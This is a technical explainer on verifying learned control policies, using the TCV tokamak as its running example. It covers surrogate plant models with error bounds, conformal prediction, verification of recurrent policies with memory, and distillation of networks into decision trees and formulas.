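The unknown ψ is the poloidal magnetic flux, whose contours trace the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces. R is the distance from the tokamak's central axis, p is the pressure, T is R times the magnetic field that runs the long way around the ring, and μ₀ is a physical constant. The operator Δ* combines second spatial derivatives of ψ, and primes mark derivatives with respect to ψ.

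The right-hand side depends on ψ and applies only inside the plasma, whose edge is a contour of ψ. FGE therefore has to solve for the flux, the plasma region, and the coil and vessel currents together. *An adaptive Newton-based free-boundary Grad-Shafranov solver* (2024) describes even solving such problems numerically as challenging when the solver must be both accurate and scalable.

FGE uses Newton's method. If x is the old state and y the new one, all the equations together have the form F(y, x) = 0. For a single variable, each iteration replaces a guess y with

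y − F(y, x)/F′(y, x),

where F′ is the derivative with respect to y. On a TCV discharge, FGE needed about 2.1 iterations per time step to bring the remaining imbalance in the equations below 10⁻⁸. A small imbalance does not guarantee a small error in y, because F may change very slowly in some direction.

A tool cannot enclose the solutions by running the same iteration on intervals. Subtracting one interval from another never gives a result narrower than the first, so the enclosure of y would never shrink. The interval Newton method avoids this by evaluating F only at the midpoint m of a candidate interval Y:

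N(Y) = m − F(m, X)/F′(Y, X),

where X is the set of old states. If F′(Y, X) excludes zero and N(Y) lies inside Y, then every old state in X has exactly one solution in Y, and N(Y) contains it.

In FGE, F′ is a matrix with up to about 1,900 rows, and the tool would have to bound its inverse for every state in the set. It would also have to enclose the search for the plasma's edge, in which FGE compares possible wall contacts and X-points. The derivatives jump when the edge switches from one to the other. Degrave and colleagues ran five simulator steps per control step, so a one-second discharge would require 50,000 of these enclosures.

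A proof about FGE would also be limited by its physical simplifications. Degrave and colleagues did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and instead described the pressure and current profiles with polynomials. Besides the total current, these had two free parameters, one for the pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. Both change with time in a real discharge.

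Experiments on the DIII-D tokamak suggest that this omission matters. Subbotin and colleagues trained their controllers in a simulator that includes heat transport and concluded that how temperature and pressure evolve strongly affects control quality. In one discharge with stronger heating than the reference case, the plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall because the pressure was higher and the controller produced 15 per cent less total coil current. Later controllers, trained with measured temperature and density profiles, handled changes in heating better.

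FGE can closely reproduce a real discharge when its pressure and current distribution are continually adjusted to match a reconstruction from measurements. Heiß and colleagues simulated 1.7 seconds of a TCV discharge this way in 226 seconds of computing, and the plasma's shape and position nearly matched the reconstruction. The test supports FGE's magnetic model, but because of the adjustments it gives little evidence of how well FGE would predict a new discharge.

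### Linear models with an error bound

The simplest substitute for FGE is a linear model with a disturbance:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + e(k), with |e(k)| ≤ ε.

A proof about the linear model also holds for FGE if someone proves that ε bounds the difference between the two models for every state and command the loop can reach. For a function of one variable whose second derivative is at most M in magnitude, the linearisation error at distance r is at most Mr²/2. FGE calculates first derivatives at a given state, but a proof would need a bound like M over a whole region.

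In the simulated kick test described earlier, the linear model took 0.9 milliseconds per step and the full model took 10.5. The error caused by touching the wall shrank once the plasma had returned to near its original position, so a single ε large enough to cover contact with the wall would be larger than necessary near the equilibrium.

A bound that varies with the state and command avoids this. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) estimate such a bound on the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator, then design a controller that tolerates it. They tested the method on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, both in simulation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random behavior and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Neither bound covers the remaining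 difference between the simulator and the real machine.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares a simulator with hardware to estimate the gap between them, then widens the simulator's predictions by that estimate. The resulting set contains the real motion with high probability. In the example shown for a four-legged robot, the real motion stayed inside the widened predictions.

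### A learned surrogate adds error at every step

A surrogate can also be a neural network trained to predict the next state. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine such a network with a neural policy and compute reachable sets for the pair, adding a statistical bound on the prediction error. They tested this in seven simulated settings, including a drone and a cart-pole.

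The error bound enters the enclosure at every step, like the fixed error e in the earlier recursion for the enclosure's width. Take L = 0.95, as in the example of TCV's tall plasma. Suppose the starting position is uncertain by 1 millimetre and the surrogate predicts one step ahead to within 0.1 millimetres. In millimetres, the enclosure's half-width after k steps is

r(k) = 0.95ᵏ + 2(1 − 0.95ᵏ).

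The first term comes from the starting uncertainty and the second from the surrogate. The second is larger after eight steps, or 0.8 milliseconds. After 50 steps it accounts for 1.85 of the 1.92 millimetres. With an error of 1 millimetre per step, r would approach 20 millimetres, the whole tolerance on the boundary, even if the starting position were known exactly.

This calculation assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that assumption enlarges the final set for a simulated linear system with five state variables. They fitted a model to data and compared two ways of allowing for its errors. After only five steps, adding a separate bound at each step gave a set with 11 times the volume of one that used a single bound on the accumulated error, or about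 1.6 times the width per dimension.

The error accumulates because the whole trajectory is predicted from its starting state and recorded commands, which works poorly for an unstable plant. In TCV's tall plasma, an uncorrected displacement grows about 1.2-million-fold in 100 control steps, so an error of one nanometre would become more than a millimetre. Modelling the plasma and its controller as one system would avoid this growth, but the model would then apply only to that controller.

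### Models widened until they contain the data

Another approach enlarges a model's disturbances until its reachable sets contain every recorded measurement. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) defines a model as *reachset-conformant* if, for every possible test and time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce. Safety properties transfer from the model to the machine exactly when this condition holds, but finite data can confirm it only for the recorded cases.

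For a fixed model, finding small disturbance sets that contain the data is a linear optimisation problem. On a simulated chain of water tanks with 100 measured levels, the calculation took 8.5 seconds for ten tests of four time steps each, so the 92 sensor readings on TCV alone would not rule out the method. But the form of the disturbance matters. When Lützow and Althoff allowed only simple additive errors in a model of a chaotic system, the widened model contained the original data but sometimes missed measurements from later tests.

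Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied conformance to a real six-joint robot arm. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion and treated each sampling instant as the start of a new test. This gave 497,880 tests per joint, but the tests overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than the same number of independent tests would.

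They widened six models to fit the recordings and used each to choose the gains of a conventional controller. The simplest models ignored the delay in sending commands and receiving measurements, and the real robot became unstable with the gains chosen from them. One of these models gave a position gain for the first joint about 27 times as high as the most detailed model did. In a new run, all measurements fell within the sets predicted by the most detailed model.

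Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to a machine, and the original recordings did not capture the dynamics that the high gains excited. Their remedy is to run each new controller on the robot, add the data and repeat the design, but the first run then happens before anyone knows whether the model covers that controller.

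### Reachable sets computed from data

A tool can also skip the choice of a single model. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) encloses every model consistent with the recordings and a known bound on the noise. For a plant of the form

x(k+1) = ax(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 0.1,

a recorded move from 1 to 0.7 shows that a lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The tool computes each reachable set for that whole range. The true model is in the range, so the guarantee is deterministic if the plant really has this form and the noise bound is correct. With a noise bound of 0.3, the same recording would allow a = 1, and the enclosure would grow at every step even if the true system were stable.

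Uncertainty about the model can make these sets very large. Huang and colleagues gave the method the true noise bound and 200 recorded trajectories of their five-dimensional system. With independent noise in each variable, its sets had on average 47 million times the volume of those from their own statistical method, or about 34 times the width per dimension. With identical noise in all five variables, they had only 2.6 times the volume. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final volume by 16 per cent with independent noise.

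The larger sets come with a stronger guarantee, since they cover every noise sequence within the bound. But for nonlinear plants, the method also needs a limit on how quickly f can change with its inputs, which is hard to establish without equations.

### Conformal prediction

Huang and colleagues' statistical method is based on *conformal prediction*, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound on future errors. In its simplest form, an engineer records n independent trajectories, finds the largest prediction error on each, and takes the largest of these as the bound. If more than 5 per cent of future trajectories would have errors above this bound, all n recordings must have come from the remaining trajectories, which has a probability of at most 0.95ⁿ. This probability falls below 5 per cent at n = 59.

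Fifty-nine trajectories are enough to cover 95 per cent of future ones with 95 per cent confidence. The number needed rises with the reliability required, but it does not depend on the horizon or the state dimension, because each trajectory contributes a single score. Allowing only one failure in 10,000 runs at the same confidence would take about 30,000 trajectories. Simulating that many one-second discharges at the speed of Heiß and colleagues' simulation would take 45 days on one desktop processor, and the result would apply only to the FGE simulator. The same guarantee for TCV itself would require about 30,000 real discharges.

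Conformal sets can also leave out dangerous but rare states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future sample with the chosen probability but may be far from the full reachable set.

The guarantee also depends on future trajectories coming from the same conditions as the recordings, and a new controller can change those conditions. Huang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of statistical bound, all calibrated on data with random commands. The table shows the percentage of new trajectories that stayed inside the sets, against a target of 95 per cent.

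| Test conditions | Bound on accumulated prediction error | Bound on distance from the model's predicted sets | Box around recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recordings | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the initial set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New feedback controller | 100.0 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and constant extreme command | 100.0 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The first method kept its coverage because its errors come mainly from noise, which does not depend on the controller. Its sets had about six times the volume of the others. The difference in coverage matters to anyone who records data with a conventional controller and uses it to verify a neural policy. But the result comes from a short simulation of a linear system, and a larger model error would weaken the advantage.

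### When the missing model is the camera's

When a policy uses a camera, the plant may have simple equations while the relation between its state and the image does not. One solution is to train a generative network to produce images from the state. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022) did this for an aircraft taxiing on a runway in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, and the verification of the braking system described earlier takes a similar approach. In both cases, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

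*Bridging Dimensions* (2023) instead approximates the image-based controller with several small networks that take physical quantities as inputs. A reachability tool computes reachable sets for the small networks and enlarges them by a conformal bound on the difference between these networks and the original controller, measured either in commands or in whole trajectories. This avoids modelling images, but it gives a statistical statement about real or simulated images rather than a deterministic proof about generated ones.

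A third option applies when a separate network first reduces the image to a quantity such as a car's position in its lane. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) models the camera and this network as the true quantity plus an error. It uses data to bound the error separately in different parts of the state space, so the bounds can be tighter where the network is more accurate. Because the method also uses the known equations of motion, it can give smaller reachable sets than a purely statistical prediction of the trajectory.

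An error bound for individual images has to be very reliable to support a claim about a whole run. At 20 images per second, a five-second run uses 100 images. The simplest calculation adds up the failure probabilities for each image, so if the bound fails on 1 per cent of images, the total is 100 per cent and there is no guarantee for the run. By the same calculation, a 95 per cent guarantee would need a failure rate of at most 0.05 per cent per image. Ma and colleagues avoid a similar problem when predicting the plant's motion by scoring whole trajectories, with a weight for each time step.

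### Is a proof about an imperfect model worth having?

The robot arm is a good example for sceptics. Its model agreed with almost half a million recorded tests per joint but still led to controller gains that made the arm unstable. If a proof's assumption about model error is false, the proof doesn't provide even an approximate guarantee.

Such proofs are still useful because they reduce a claim about every possible trajectory to specific conditions that engineers can test. For example, TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck at zero current when a coil's current reverses and the policy requests too little voltage. The training simulator represents the supplies only by delays and offsets, so a proof based on it would miss this fault. But the proof could assume that the supplies respond normally, and engineers could work out how much voltage a reversal needs. A verification tool could then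 check that the policy always requests enough, and a monitor could check the same condition during a discharge, since the control system has both the current and the command. Degrave and colleagues addressed the problem in training by penalising currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage during reversals.

Written assumptions would also have helped on DIII-D. A proof valid for a stated range of plasma pressure would have shown that stronger heating needed testing before the discharge.

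Monitoring during operation is harder to rely on. It can check only what the sensors show in real time, and TCV has no direct measurement of the plasma's boundary. It also needs a safe response to a violation. A robot arm can often brake when its motion departs from the prediction, so a proof with a monitored error bound could be useful there even if the model is sometimes wrong. For TCV's tall plasma, a monitor would have to detect the error and a fallback controller would have to regain control, all within about 2 milliseconds. The fallback would also need its own evidence that it works outside the range of the original model.

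## What changes when the policy has memory?

A policy with memory can issue different commands for the same measurement, depending on what happened earlier. A proof therefore has to track the contents of the memory as well as the state of the plant. This is only slightly harder for a simple memory, such as a running average, but much harder for recurrent networks, which learn what to remember. An exact closed-loop analysis from March 2026 covered 12 memory units over four control steps.

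### Why would a policy need memory?

Measurements from a single instant often leave out part of the state. On TCV, the policy receives no measurement of the plasma's resistivity or the currents in the vessel wall, but past measurements contain information about both. Degrave and colleagues gave memory to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. A recurrent critic with 718,337 parameters produced better policies than feedforward critics with up to 3.4 million. They kept the policy feedforward because it had to run in real time.

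Delays also make the past relevant. Degrave and colleagues included fixed delays in the simulated sensors and power supplies, and they computed each command from the previous step's measurements. A proof that ignores such a delay can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a displacement grows by 15 per cent per step, as in TCV's tall plasma, and the command subtracts 1.05 times the measured displacement. Without a delay,

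x(k+1) = 1.15x(k) − 1.05x(k) = 0.1x(k),

so the displacement almost disappears within two steps. If the command uses the previous measurement instead,

x(k+1) = 1.15x(k) − 1.05x(k−1),

and the displacement oscillates, growing by about 2.5 per cent per step.

Memory can also remove steady-state error, a constant offset from the target. A feedforward policy issues the same command while its inputs stay the same, so a small offset can persist indefinitely. An integrator adds up the error over time, and its output keeps changing until the error is gone.

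### Adding the memory to the state

Engineers can give a policy memory by passing it several past observations, by computing an integral or average as an extra input, or by using recurrent layers. In each case, a verification tool can treat the memory m as part of the state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where u(k) = policy(y(k), m(k)),
m(k+1) = update(y(k), m(k)).

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses this formulation, with separate initial sets for the plant and the memory.

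The table shows the effect on a plant with 12 state variables, all of which the policy observes. LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit) are common types of recurrent layer.

| Policy's memory | Numbers in memory | Total state | How the memory changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | – |
| Running average of one error | 1 | 13 | linear formula |
| Ten-step history (current state and nine earlier ones) | 108 | 120 | copying |
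| GRU with 256 units | 256 | 268 | learned gates |
| LSTM with 256 units | 512 | 524 | learned gates |

An LSTM stores two numbers per unit, so 256 units add 512 variables. With 12 inputs, the layer would have about 275,000 parameters, slightly more than the whole TCV policy.

The ten-step history is easier to handle than its 120-number state suggests, because at each step the tool simply copies 108 of those numbers. Zonotopes can do this without error while preserving the dependence between old and new states. If the memory starts at a known value, the initial set also has only 12 dimensions to split. A stability certificate lacks this advantage because it must hold throughout a region of the enlarged state space. For the LSTM, halving such a region along every dimension would produce about 10¹⁵⁸ pieces.

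Delays can be included with fairly little extra state. For the one-step delay on TCV, a tool needs to store only the 19 previous voltage commands, not the 92 measurements they were computed from.

The verification competition largely avoids memory. Sasaki and colleagues define its controllers as feedforward networks that receive the current state of the plant. The aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS is a partial exception, because it stores the previous advisory as part of the state and uses it to select which of nine networks runs next. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this combination of several networks and discrete time, so their developers wrote custom algorithms. CROWN-Reach proved at each step that only one advisory was possible, so it never had to track several at once.

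### How did researchers reduce TCV's steady-state error?

Degrave and colleagues noticed steady-state errors in some quantities and suggested a recurrent policy as a remedy. They warned that such a policy might adapt too closely to the simulator and then fail on the machine. Tracey and colleagues shared this concern and chose a simpler solution in their 2023 follow-up. They kept the network feedforward, calculated the average error in the plasma current since the start of control, and gave the network this average as an extra input:

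ē(k) = (e(1) + … + e(k)) / k.

They compared three training runs with this input and three without it, on a simulated one-second task with fixed targets. The average considerably reduced the bias in the plasma current, while shape errors were slightly higher. Their experiments on TCV tested other improvements, so the evidence for this one comes from simulation.

For verification, this is a convenient form of memory. It adds one variable, with a linear update:

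ē(k) = ē(k−1) + (e(k) − ē(k−1))/k.

If every error lies between −w and w, so does their average. The bound on their sum grows with the number of steps, reaching ±10,000w after 10,000 steps.

The average also has disadvantages. A constant error produces a constant average, so the loop can settle with some error remaining, which a true integrator would not allow. The weight 1/k also changes at every step, so a tool cannot stop early when a new enclosure fits inside an older one. An exponentially decaying average, which Tracey and colleagues mention as an alternative, avoids the second problem because its weights are fixed.

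Tracey and colleagues also suggest state-space models for future policies. In the simplest versions, the memory follows a fixed linear equation, which zonotopes can handle exactly, and only the layers in between are nonlinear. In some newer versions, such as Mamba, the equation's coefficients depend on the input, which brings back the products that make LSTMs difficult to verify.

### Why are gates hard to enclose?

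Each LSTM unit stores a cell value c and an output h. At every step it computes

c(k+1) = F·c(k) + I·G,
h(k+1) = O·tanh(c(k+1)).

The gates F, I and O are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, and G is a tanh with values between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current observation and on the whole layer's previous outputs. F controls how much of the old value the unit keeps, I controls how much new information it adds, and O controls how much of the result it passes on.

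Enclosing F·c(k) is difficult because both factors are uncertain, as with products in the plant equations. If F lies between 0.8 and 1 and c(k) lies in an interval of width 0.5, the tightest parallel linear bounds are 0.05 apart, a tenth of that interval's width. A layer with 256 units has 768 such products and 1,280 S-shaped functions per step, or 38,400 products over 50 steps.

The cell value also carries errors forward. If F is close to 1, most of the excess width from one step remains in the next. But F stays below some maximum F̄ < 1 when the observations are bounded, because h always lies between −1 and 1. Since I·G also lies between −1 and 1,

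|c(k+1)| ≤ F̄|c(k)| + 1,

so a cell that starts within 1/(1 − F̄) of zero never leaves that range. For F̄ = 0.99 the limit is 100, which is valid for all time but probably too loose to prove anything useful about the plant.

A related property is input-to-state stability, which means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and that the influence of the starting state fades. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) analyzes this property for LSTMs that model physical systems and bases a probabilistic safety check on the resulting bounds.

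Memory can cause trouble even without gates. Hosseini and colleagues give a small example that starts at z(0) = 0 and receives two new inputs between 0 and 1 at each step:

z(k+1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z(k)).

The second inner term is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at zero. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, by [0, 1] and [0, 2], so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 50 after 50 steps. With linear bounds, it would still rise by 0.5 per step. A mixed-integer encoding keeps the relation between the two terms and gives the exact answer.

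### What can the memory contain at the start?

A proof about a recurrent policy needs an assumption about its initial memory. The simplest is that it starts at zero, which is realistic if the software resets the network before each run. On TCV, a recurrent policy could start from zero when it takes over from the conventional controller. If it instead processed measurements before the handover to build up a useful memory, the proof would have to cover every memory it could hold at the handover.

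Allowing the memory to take any value in a box is safe but can be very pessimistic, because most combinations may never occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) measured this effect for agents that move around a grid while avoiding obstacles. On the smallest grid, a policy with a four-unit GRU chose an unsafe action 24 per cent of the time when its memory was sampled uniformly from a box, compared with 1.4 per cent when only memories that could actually occur were counted.

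Their method trains a classifier on memories recorded during the policy's training and discards samples that the classifier labels as impossible. On the smallest grid, it discarded about 87 per cent of a million samples. The method handled networks with up to 32 units in a fraction of a second. A method based on linear bounds took almost four minutes with four units and 18 minutes with eight, and had not finished after 45 minutes with 12, although the grids grew along with the networks.

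The faster method estimates the share of memories that lead to unsafe actions, but it does not prove that unsafe actions are impossible. For the policy with 12 units, the estimate was 0.8 per cent, with an error margin of 2.6 percentage points. The estimate depends on how well the recorded memories represent those the policy will have in use. Each check covers a single decision at a given position, not the agent's motion over time.

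### Methods for recurrent networks on their own

Several methods analyze a recurrent network over a given range of input sequences, without a plant that turns its outputs into new inputs. The most direct is unrolling, which here means making one copy of the network for each time step and passing each copy's memory to the next.

An inductive invariant, an invariant set that contains the initial memory, avoids the copies. In Hosseini and colleagues' example, the set containing only z = 0 is an invariant, so checking one step proves the result for all time. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) use invariants to reduce recurrent problems to feedforward ones in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. They found this orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. But a poorly chosen invariant can be too large to prove the property, and good ones are hard to find for complicated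 networks.

In 2023 Tran and colleagues extended the star sets of the verification tool NNV to recurrent networks. A star set describes points as combinations of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the coefficients. The tool updates this set from one step to the next, so it does not have to unroll the network. Choi and colleagues later introduced a sparser version that scales better.

None of these results automatically carries over to a closed loop. Take a plant and a controller memory that each shrink by a tenth per step when left alone, and connect them:

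x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − h(k),
h(k+1) = 0.9h(k) + x(k).

The combined state now spirals outwards, growing by about 35 per cent per step. A proof that the controller's memory is stable would be correct, but the loop would still fail.

### Results in closed loop

In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues used unrolling to verify a recurrent agent together with its environment over a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues extended this to several agents and to requirements with no time limit. Their faster method carries bounds on the plant and memory together through each step. If the bounds are too loose, a mixed-integer solver searches for an exact answer, using the bounds to rule out cases in advance. They report speedups of up to ten times over earlier work on standard reinforcement-learning tasks.

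The exact method requires piecewise-linear equations, so it suits recurrent networks with ReLU, but an LSTM's gates would first need a piecewise-linear approximation. As with other mixed-integer encodings, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Verifying requirements with no time limit involves searching for invariants that cover both the plant and the memory, but no algorithm can settle every case, which is also true for feedforward policies.

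*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids unrolling by using hybrid zonotopes. The method records which memory values and layer inputs come from the same starting state, so it never combines values from different histories. It can compute exact reachable sets for ReLU networks. To save time, a user can limit how many neurons are treated exactly. The method then approximates the neurons with the smallest area between the ReLU curve and its enclosing triangle, since these should add the least error.

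Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. One recurrent network with four memory units replaces the plant equations, and another with eight replaces the controller. The exact sets cover four steps, or 0.4 seconds. By the fourth step, the calculation included nine neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative, up from three after the first. If the number kept rising by about two per step, a 50-step horizon would involve roughly 100 such neurons.

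These sets are exact for the two networks but come with no bound on how far the networks differ from the original plant and controller. The assumption of zero initial memory is also questionable for the plant. In Zhang and Xu's equations, the plant network receives only the command, so its memory must represent the carts' positions and velocities. Those values start away from zero, and setting the initial memory to zero discards them.

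Stability conditions also exist for recurrent controllers. Zhang and Xu cite work that designs stable recurrent controllers using linear matrix inequalities, which are constraints that standard solvers can check efficiently. They also cite a 2025 study of stability within a limited region.

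## Can a learned policy be made small or regular enough to verify?

A learned policy can be made small or regular enough to verify when the plant has a few state variables. Researchers have replaced neural policies with decision trees and short formulas and proved properties of the replacements. On one competition benchmark, changing only how the policy was trained cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. But none of these methods simplifies the plant. A proof about a replacement policy also applies to the original network only if someone bounds the difference between the two.

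### What a proof about a smaller policy covers

Distillation trains a small policy, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. A proof about the student can be extended to the teacher if, for some known ρ,

|teacher(x) − student(x)| ≤ ρ for every x in the region the loop can reach.

The tool then verifies the student with an extra disturbance of up to ρ in every command, which covers the teacher's behavior. For the earlier one-dimensional plant, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 0.5u(k), with the student u = −x, the teacher's loop is x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + 0.5d(k), where d(k) is the difference between the two policies' commands and |d(k)| ≤ ρ. The teacher's state therefore settles to within 0.5ρ/0.3, or about 1.7ρ, of zero. If ρ is unknown, the proof covers only the student, so the student has to be the policy that runs on the machine.

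Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, show how to compute ρ when both policies are networks. They join the two into one larger network that sends the same input to both and subtracts their outputs. A reachability tool then bounds the size of this difference. The tool has to keep track of the shared input, or even identical networks would seem to differ. At each control step, it passes the set of states through the smaller student network and widens the resulting commands by ρ. (The published formula widens them by only ρ/2, which is too little. If the student always outputs 0 and the teacher always outputs 1, then ρ is 1, and a margin of one half does not cover the teacher's output.) Xiang and Shao report that this method greatly reduced verification time for a neural cruise controller. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*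 (2023) also shrinks networks to make them easier to verify.

The large network now appears only in an open-loop problem, where verification tools can handle far more parameters. However, the bound ρ must hold for every observation that can occur during the run, and it becomes loose when those observations span a wide region. The error also accumulates as the loop runs, as it does with a learned surrogate.

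A high rate of agreement on test data cannot take the place of ρ. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of five simulated drones that move around a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 decision nodes and chose the same action as the network in 97.9 per cent of held-out cases. A model checker put the probability of a collision at 0.3 per cent for the trees. For the networks, the worst-case bound is

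0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

where 200 is the number of steps and 0.021 the rate of disagreement. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. To guarantee a collision probability below 1 per cent, the trees would have to agree with the networks more than 99.996 per cent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of runs. That is good evidence that the result transfers, but it is a test and not a proof.

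### Distilling a network into a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above 0.02, and outputs the command stored at the leaf it reaches. The command is constant within each leaf, so a verification tool has no activation functions to approximate.

The best-known way to extract such a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works in rounds:

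1. Run the current policy in simulation and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that states appear in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between the network's expected reward and the reward after the worst possible action.
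4. Fit a new tree to the resampled data.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best-performing tree. Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit. The weighting in step 3 devotes more of the tree's limited nodes to states where a wrong action does the most harm. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger, an earlier method without the weighting, needed 7,967.

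| Task | VIPER's tree | Score of tree and network | What Bastani and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 and 21 | How far five chosen states can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | both perfect | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
| Cart and pole | 3 nodes | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

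The Pong tree receives seven quantities, such as the ball's position and velocity, whereas the original network takes the screen image as input. The proof therefore doesn't cover the extraction of those quantities from the image. The cart-pole proof uses linearised equations and starting values within 0.05 of zero.

In simplified Pong, the first tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the proof attempt revealed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues removed it by adding one node to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also have worked. The proof then took less than five seconds.

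Ten steps are far too few to judge a cart-and-pole policy. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new VIPER trees for a standard version of the task and selected three with nearly perfect scores. All three passed verification for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and they found actual failures in two of them. One of these two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test with 1,000 random starts would have had about a one-in-8,000 chance of finding a failure in that tree.

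VESPA uses such failures to improve a tree. Its verifier splits the set of states along the boundaries between leaves, so that each piece has a single action, and then propagates each piece forward with interval arithmetic. If a piece leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the next training runs from there. The input trees were trained directly with reinforcement learning, without a neural network as teacher. On a hill-climbing car with two state variables, König and colleagues obtained a tree with a proof for all 200 steps in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when they retrained without the failures. The average score rose from 84 to 92.

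The cart and pole, with four state variables, was harder. The average number of verified steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree reached 200 verified steps, and 40 of the 48 attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory. A tree removes the error from activation functions, but every leaf boundary that crosses the set of states splits it into more pieces for the verifier to follow.

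### When the tree outgrows the network

VIPER does not find the smallest possible tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees can perform as well, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's trees for having many nodes. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 thresholds and 4,879 leaves with six joint commands each, or about 34,000 numbers. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a common size for this task, has about 5,700 parameters.

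Finely graded commands are the main reason. Suppose the ideal command is the average of d measurements, each between −1 and 1, and every leaf issues a constant command over a box of possible measurements. To keep the error below 0.1 everywhere, the ideal command may vary by at most 0.2 within a leaf, so the sides of its box can average at most 0.2. Such a box fills no more than one part in 10ᵈ of the whole range, so the tree needs at least 10ᵈ leaves. With 92 measurements, as in the TCV policy, that is at least 10⁹² leaves. Real plasma measurements depend strongly on one another and fill only a small part of that range, but even ten independent quantities would require ten billion leaves.

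Leaves that contain linear formulas avoid this problem when the policy is nearly linear. Bastani and colleagues used them to prove that a three-node tree stabilises the cart and pole from any state within 0.03 of the target, although they distilled this tree from a conventional optimal controller, not a neural network. Neither the earlier network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, despite their perfect scores.

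### Formulas and smaller networks

A formula can be much shorter than a tree. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, replaced a pendulum's neural policy with

u = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

where η is the angle and ω its rate of change. Their algorithm starts with both coefficients at zero and changes them at random. It keeps changes that bring the formula's commands closer to the network's, with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. A solver then looks for an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. If it fails, the search continues with a new formula. For the pendulum, the solver found an invariant, which proves that a start within 20 degrees of upright never leads to a fall. The proof has no time limit, but it uses polynomial approximations of the equations and discrete time steps.

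*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) describes a more general search, in which an evolutionary algorithm builds formulas from addition, multiplication and division up to a chosen length. It also fits small networks to the large one by minimising the mean squared error over recorded states. A small mean error does not rule out a large error in some rarely visited state, so neither the formulas nor the small networks come with a value for ρ.

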